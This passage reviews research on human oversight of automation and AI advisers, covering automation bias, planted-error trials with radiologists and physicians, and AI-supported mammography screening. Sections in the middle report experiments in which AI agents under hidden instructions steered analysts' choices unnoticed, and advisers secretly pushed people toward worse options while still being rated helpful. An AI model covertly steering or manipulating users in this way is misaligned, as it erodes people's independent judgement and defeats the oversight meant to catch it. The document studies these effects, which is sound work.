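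Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a middle level of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were more boxes than anyone could handle, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers compared ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both watched the screen, generated options, selected one and carried it out. In trials where the automation failed, the students had to take over completely three times in ten minutes, for a minute each time.

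Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the work themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when more was automated and the computer also helped generate options. More automation was better by another measure, because students missed the most boxes when they worked entirely by hand.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of the correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation improves performance, −1 if every step makes it worse, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

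| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help while it worked but hurt once it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose sharply with more automation. The trade-off was clearest in an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. More automation improved their routine work and lowered their workload, but reduced their awareness of what the arm was doing.

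The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of design, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. In breast screening, software that marks suspicious areas would, by this distinction, be safer than software that recommends whether to recall the woman.

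The results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six contributed to the correlation of −0.90. Those two had correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis. The explanation is plausible, but two experiments from one group can't establish where the line is.

The method also measures how consistently automation hurt performance, but not by how much. A half-second delay and a crash would both count as worse performance if the difference was statistically significant. Any difference that wasn't significant counted as a tie, so small experiments could miss a real effect. Designers can't use these correlations to calculate whether the benefit during routine operation outweighs the extra harm after a failure.

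### How far the pattern extends

The engineer David Kaber has argued that individual experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results. For his 1999 study with Endsley, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.03 between the level of automation and performance after a failure. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that refining the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's doubts about using it in design.

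Jamieson and Skraaning make the more basic objection that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They therefore doubt that experiments can predict performance in a control room, and would rather develop design principles from observations of complex work.

The way automation fails in experiments gives this objection some support. Kaber and Endsley's computer simply handed over control, and the aid in Skitka's experiment either gave no message or contradicted a gauge that was always right. In a real plant, a faulty sensor may lead the automation to respond appropriately to false readings, or the automation may enter a mode that the operator doesn't recognise. The operator then has to work out what has failed before taking over. More automation could make that harder, which would strengthen the lumberjack effect, but it could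 also keep the plant stable while the operator investigates.

Findings from partially automated cars are mixed too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload with the system on, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A driver who looks away more but feels no less busy may not realise that their supervision has changed.

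The trade-off is still a reasonable starting assumption for a new system. An organisation that expects people to take over after a failure should test whether they can, rather than infer it from how well they perform while the automation works.

### Testing the remedies

In another experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce missed failures. The 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, and the pairs did no better than people working alone. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

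If two people had each independently missed events at that average rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A gap that large should have been visible with 48 crews of each size. Either the co-pilots were too busy to watch or each student relied on the other, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Reminders did not significantly reduce mistakes either, whether students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid or learned in training that they must check each one. Mistakes fell only when training explained how people over-rely on automated aids and which mistakes result. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid did not report. An explanation can make someone question an instruction on the screen, but the aid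 gives no instruction to question when it misses an event.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes, more pessimistically, that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Skitka's result fits the conclusion about training if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained group followed over 40% of the wrong instructions.

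Letting people experience automation failures during training may work better than telling them about failures. Earlier research found that such training affects how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it. The participants therefore hadn't practised for the failure they faced, and the performance of well-trained operators might drop less when automation fails.

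Another approach is to give people the work back from time to time, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. In adaptive automation, tasks move between person and machine during the work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested a fast version of this. Eighteen young adults did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated the cycle four times, while six others worked without automation. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, although the benefit shrank as they gained practice. Performance didn't suffer when they took the task back.

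This shows that frequent handovers needn't be disruptive, but not that they make people better monitors. During the automated periods, people reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the researchers introduced, depending on the task. Other research better supports the benefit to monitoring, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to people can prevent complacency. Who decides on the handover may matter too. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, people performed better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it.

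Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers do some of the work without AI. This does little harm if people do the work nearly as well as the AI, but if they do it much worse, their mistakes on those cases cause harm. To avoid this, overseers could practice on simulated cases or old ones with known answers, provided these resemble the real work closely enough to exercise their skills and attention.

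As a third remedy, Onnasch and colleagues recommend in the meta-analysis leaving at least part of the choice of action to the person where taking over after a failure is a serious concern. However, they found no level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks. Leaving more of the choice to the person makes them readier for a failure but worsens routine performance, which is worthwhile only if failures are common or severe enough.

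A separate source of information may help people notice when automation fails. In an air traffic control experiment with 192 participants, some had software that resolved conflicts between aircraft, while others also had software that highlighted the conflicts. When only the resolving software failed, people with the highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner and were eight percentage points less likely to miss it. The same approach with AI would need a second source that doesn't share the first one's errors, because two displays driven by the same model could both be wrong at the same time.

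### One pilot at the controls

Regulators may have to judge a new division of work before any airline or hospital has tried it. For example, under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly an airliner during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the proposal that combined risk assessment with evidence from flight simulators. The study, which EASA published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

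Several of the unsolved problems concerned how two pilots check each other. A pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become incapacitated with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot could be too groggy to help right after waking, and until then nobody would cross-check the flying pilot's actions. The risk therefore depends both on how well one person can fly a modern aircraft and on how quickly a second person can return to the job.

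A simulator study can show that a tired pilot reacts late or that nobody notices an error. It can hardly show that leaving one pilot at the controls would cause more crashes, because fatal accidents happen on fewer than one airline flight in a million. This study didn't show that, so the regulator, EASA, had to decide who bore the burden of proof. It put the burden on those who wanted to remove the second pilot. If it had asked for proof that one pilot was more dangerous, it might have allowed the proposal on the same evidence.

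### From the laboratory to the workplace

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. When two similar groups do the same task and only one has an automated aid, the aid is very likely the cause of any large difference in missed events. Researchers can rarely draw that conclusion from workplace records, because organisations tend to automate some kinds of work and not others.

The percentages are much harder to apply outside the laboratory. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students and only three used experts. Experience made no visible difference to the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to rule one out. Professionals have more training than students and more to lose, which should make them more careful, but they also spend years working with systems that almost never fail, which may make them less careful.

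Automation fails far more often in the laboratory than in the workplace. In Skitka's first experiment the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, and in the complacency experiment the automation missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes. If people pay less attention as failures become rarer, they could catch a much smaller share of failures at work than in the laboratory. Sessions of an hour or two also can't show deskilling, because people don't lose job skills that quickly.

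Skitka's students could compare the aid with gauges that were always right, and a glance was enough to settle any disagreement between the two. People working with AI often lack such a quick and reliable check.

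## Experiments on people working with AI advisers and agents

Someone who gets a diagnosis or a statistical method from an AI system often has to think through the same problem to judge the advice. Researchers test how well people judge such advice by comparing a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together, or by planting errors in the advice.

### When the pair does worse than one partner alone

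*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which gave 370 comparisons. On average, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, which was usually the AI, by a small gap of 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so AI usually helped the person.

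The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

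The hotel review results fit the rule that a checker helps only if they catch more errors than they introduce. The AI alone misjudged 27 of every 100 reviews. People caught some of those errors but overruled so many correct answers that the pair misjudged 31.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text. The gain could have been due to chance, since only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Creative tasks may suit pairs better because the person and the AI can divide the work, whereas a yes-or-no decision leaves the person little to do except agree or disagree. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

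In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about people who check AI advice, but it can't show whether a different division of the work would work better.

Most of these experiments also predate today's language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 did only slightly better than those with just the usual resources, with median scores for diagnostic reasoning of 76% and 74%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

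Later results are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a second randomised trial of GPT-4, in which the model modestly improved physicians' performance on decisions about patient care. The paper also cites work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have training in AI or when the workflow has them collaborate with it. The first trial gave physicians a tool without assigning it a particular role, which may explain part of the difference.

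Whether AI advice helps also depends on how much the person already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared.

### Radiologists and planted errors

An average score mixes cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show how often people catch an error. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) looked at the two kinds of case separately. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct,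 which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Combined over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did that well. All three groups also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

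When the advice was good, the three groups looked almost equally skilled. A hospital that tested its radiologists only while the software was giving good advice could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the study can't show how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done with none. They might have found some of those 12 images difficult anyway, but a fall from about 80% to 20% is probably too large for difficulty alone to explain. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because two neighbouring ratings can lead to the same decision about the patient.

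### Physicians and a partly wrong chatbot

One possible safeguard is to train people to question AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other group could consult recommendations that included errors the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases.

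NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, although doing so was optional. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

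The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors. That is much better than most of the radiologists in Dratsch's study did. The physicians had other resources and could ignore the chatbot, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image.

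Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have this effect, whether or not it came from AI. The trial didn't test this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If the objection is right, the result is little evidence of an effect specific to AI, and teaching physicians about the quirks of language models may not help much. It would still be a problem for human oversight, because physicians who can be misled by any wrong information are poor safeguards against an AI system that sometimes supplies it.

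The trial also had no group working without AI. Unaided physicians in the GPT-4 trial scored 74%, almost the same as the group given partly wrong advice here. Advice with errors in half the cases may have left physicians no worse off than no advice, but the two trials used different physicians and different cases, so the comparison can't prove this. This trial does show that physicians with this training still lose accuracy when the advice gets worse.

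*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the paper presents as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But this similarity can't show what physicians would do with a wrong suggestion, because a few serious errors would hardly change the overall style or content of the notes. The planted-error experiments measure those errors.

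### An AI that gets steadily worse

An AI system that is accurate when a hospital installs it may later deteriorate, for instance because it receives faulty inputs or the mix of patients changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. They recruited 48 people, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but set its suggestions to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong.

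Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before classifying the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

Over the four blocks, the share of correct final answers fell from 81% to 58%. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so 58% was also the share of wrong suggestions that participants rejected. Anyone who realized this could have scored 100% in that block by always choosing the opposite answer.

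Most participants did not notice the decline. When the researchers asked them afterwards about their experience, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The early decline would have been hard for anyone to spot. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings and 4.4 of the next ten. Two extra disagreements could easily be chance. But in the last block, the same person would disagree with the AI on eight out of ten.

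Even this didn't alert most people, perhaps partly because a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Among those who classified each sound first, initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many people, having read that the AI was 96% accurate, concluded that they were the ones making mistakes.

People didn't improve on the AI when it was working well either. In the first block, they got 81% right, while 90% of the AI's suggestions were right. They must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct suggestions, depending on how many of the incorrect ones they caught. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people's unaided first answers.

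The results might be better in a clinic, where a physician can examine the patient and knows the medical history. But a real AI system would probably deteriorate more slowly, and a busy physician has other things to do, so the decline could also be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should track an AI system's results across many patients. Someone who sees enough cases to notice a decline would then be responsible for catching it, and the physician would only have to judge the patient in front of them.

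### When either answer is defensible

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Much professional work involves choices on which competent people differ, and an adviser can strongly influence those choices without making an error. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this influence on 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data.

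The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices they faced, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and weight farms equally or by production. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent had a hidden instruction to make the best honest case for that option.

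The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so about half the time, because a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. Switching the agent's preference changed the share of analysts choosing the first option by 72 percentage points.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory comparison that needs repeating, the four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who keeps the final decision but lets the agent settle the earlier steps may therefore have less control over the result than it seems.

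KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

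Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. An auditor reading the analysts' explanations would have found little evidence of the agent's influence.

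This isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because the agent's option was never wrong. A person with no strong view can reasonably accept a good argument. The danger is that many people may accept the same argument, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't notice. When the researchers gave the agent no preference, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Two analysts who each use this model may reach the same conclusion because the model influenced them both, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

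The trial covered one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But with random assignment, an effect of 72 points is very unlikely to have come from anything except the agent's preferences.

There is still a strong argument for keeping the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 11 other analysts who did the task without AI. Of their analyses, 55% had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, which would be six of 11 and three of 50. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes instead of 65. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the analysts without AI may have been less skilled or less motivated. But a serious flaw does more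 obvious harm than a lean towards one of two defensible options, so banning the agent to protect people's independence could easily make the results worse.

An adviser with a harmful aim could exploit the same deference. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with advice from AI. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the share of people preferring a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of people, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, still called their adviser helpful, so user ratings would be a poor way to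 detect such an adviser.

### Whether expertise protects people

Results were mixed on whether expertise protects people from an AI system's influence. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, though only five radiologists were very experienced. In the heart-sound study, experience made no difference. In the Anthropic trial, according to IT之家, how far the analysts followed the agent did not reliably depend on their experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI.

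The tasks probably explain much of this. A radiologist who has seen thousands of mammograms can recognise a wrong rating, but analysts choosing between two defensible options had no error to recognise, however experienced they were. In the heart-sound task, nearly half of the participants reported no professional experience, and the others came from many specialties, including some in which physicians may seldom need to classify a heart murmur.

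Experts may also protect themselves by using AI differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud as they used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, which meant they finished less and would have been rated lower by a manager who counted finished tasks.

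The Anthropic trial found fewer serious flaws in work done with the agent. It compared using an agent with not using one, while Ma and colleagues compared people who delegated more with people who delegated less. Both results can be true, because an agent can improve the average analysis and still make some analyses worse when people delegate too much. Since Ma and colleagues' participants chose how much to delegate, it's also possible that those who would have struggled anyway delegated the most.

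### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues suggested that overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's, so that they use the agent's view as a second opinion and not as a starting point.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own decision first. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

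In the heart-sound study, participants who classified each sound before seeing the AI's suggestion did about as well overall as those who saw the suggestion first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who classified first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other group. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

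The results may conflict because the AI gave different kinds of advice. A fluent explanation can shape how a physician reads the whole case, so it makes sense to withhold it until the physician has formed a view. The heart-sound AI gave only one word, "normal" or "abnormal", which offers much less to anchor on. Judging first also made every disagreement obvious, and people who believe the machine is 96% accurate may lose confidence in their own judgment each time it disagrees with them.

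The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. Deferring less improves accuracy only if the person's judgement is better than the advice in cases where the two differ. A design that reduces deference could therefore make results worse when the AI is more accurate than the person.

Participants in the heart-sound study could change their first answer, and only the final answer counted. Their first answers in the last block were about as accurate as before, so the harm came when they revised them. Much the same happened to the Anthropic analysts who had already taken a side and then gave it up. Forming a view first gives people limited protection if the AI can then persuade them to abandon it.

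An organisation could instead record the person's first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to a reviewer, as breast screening programmes do when two readers disagree. The first person would then have no chance to change their answer to match the AI's. This adds work for the reviewer, who should also judge the case before learning which answer came from the AI. In the last block of the heart-sound study, this arrangement would have sent most cases to a reviewer, and so many disagreements would have been a warning that the AI had failed.

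### Warning people about doubtful answers

A second remedy is to tell people when to be suspicious, without changing the order. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, they worked through six cases with optional AI advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light.

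The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The uncertainty is large, but this is a better result than judging first achieved in the heart-sound study. The second cue, a rating for each case, probably produced most of the improvement because it showed physicians which cases needed scrutiny. The heart-sound participants had also seen a general accuracy figure, and it may have made them trust a failing system for longer.

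The researchers averaged case ratings from three language models of different families. These ratings gave the physicians a second source of information, much as the highlighted conflicts did for the air traffic controllers. This was more than a nudge, because three additional models had taken over part of the checking.

How well the traffic light would work in practice depends on whether the other models can detect the errors. In the trial, researchers added errors to otherwise ordinary advice, and another model might spot those quite easily. When a model makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a disease is rare or the published evidence is misleading, models trained on similar material may make the same one. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might check that answer less than they would have without the light. A hospital could measure this by collecting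 the AI's real errors and counting how many the other models flag.

### Showing both sides

Neither remedy suits a choice between two defensible options, because a traffic light can't mark either option as wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that an agent give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. In their trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The paper quoted by KIberblick attributes the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

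The trial tested neither proposal. Asking for the user's view first would help with the many decisions on which the analysts never took a side, but the 60% who switched when the agent disagreed suggest that it wouldn't be enough. Giving both arguments seems more promising, since people can't weigh a reason they haven't heard. But an agent can still favour one side through the order, length or quality of the arguments. To test whether balanced advice works, researchers could again assign the agent a hidden preference, require it to argue for both options, and measure how often people choose the one it prefers.

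Reading both sides also takes longer, so doing it for every small choice would probably bring back the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The Anthropic researchers suggest that teams decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. In the farm analysis, for example, the analyst could choose how to measure productivity and which farms to include before opening the agent, since those choices largely determined the recommendation. The agent could then write the code, where people working without it seem to have made more serious mistakes.

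## Clinical trials and before-and-after studies

In a clinical trial, researchers can change how staff and AI divide the work of caring for real patients, then measure the resulting harm. The AI makes errors at its natural rate, and the staff have a full workload. According to Sánchez, the strongest evidence that AI helps with diagnosis comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. Colonoscopy researchers have also studied how well doctors perform after the AI is switched off.

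### One radiologist or two

From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the examinations that the software scored 10 out of 10 for risk, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked the riskier images to help the radiologists read them.

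According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations had one reading by a radiologist instead of two. That is an average of 1.1 readings per woman, or 45% fewer. This almost exactly matches the fall in workload that the trial measured, so the saving came from leaving out second readings.

In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results, on cancers found between screenings. The table combines them with the trial's earlier results on detection and workload.

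| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Proxy for safety |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Closest to serious harm |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% | Lesser harm |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | – | Cost |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, affecting roughly 82 women compared with 93. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. An 18% increase would mean only one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women screened.

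The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), but this doesn't show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm, because sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, and finding harmless cancers raises it too. None of the trial's three analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but these numbers are small.

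Removing the second radiologist from nine in ten examinations therefore caused no measurable increase in harm. The AI group had both the sorting and the marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to this result.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software on Norwegian images. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. About one in eight scored lower, and under the Swedish rule only one radiologist would have had the chance to find them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. Updating the software can change which women get two readers, even if nobody intends to change the division of work.

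### Clearing scans and replacing readers

In Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women screened for breast cancer between 2022 and 2024. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that scans the software classed as low risk were counted as normal without any human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, gives a 63.6% lower workload than with standard double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had been prepared to accept.

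Signal detection theory offers one possible reason for the extra recalls. Once the software removes the easy scans, cancer is more common among the rest, so a sensible radiologist recalls women on weaker evidence. The best way to test the safety of this division of work would be to count the interval cancers among the women whose scans nobody read.

The evidence on replacing one of the two radiologists with AI has a different weakness. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). But two radiologists read every scan in that study without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. No radiologist worked with AI as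 their only partner, so the study can't show whether doing so would make radiologists more or less careful. The English trial of nearly 700,000 women should be more informative on that question if its radiologists know which scans have no second human reader.

AI can also be an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two radiologists or other trained readers examined each woman's scans as usual, and the AI then flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Reviewers looked at those scans again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. In four of the 11 cases, the scan had already gone through the usual arbitration without a recall, so the AI caught some errors that a second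 look by people had missed.

The extra reviews increased the workload by 6%, so de Vries and colleagues simulated ways of saving time elsewhere. In their main design, the AI would also replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. This would still detect the 11 extra cancers, leave recalls almost unchanged and cut readings by up to 31%. As in ScreenTrustCAD, they assumed that the first reader would work just as carefully without a human colleague, and they acknowledge that they could not test this.

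Studies of working screening programmes show similar benefits, but their designs are weaker. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, though other changes during that period could have contributed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of scan.

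### When the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around suspicious spots on the screen. According to Sánchez, in one randomised trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who gets used to the boxes might search less well without them.

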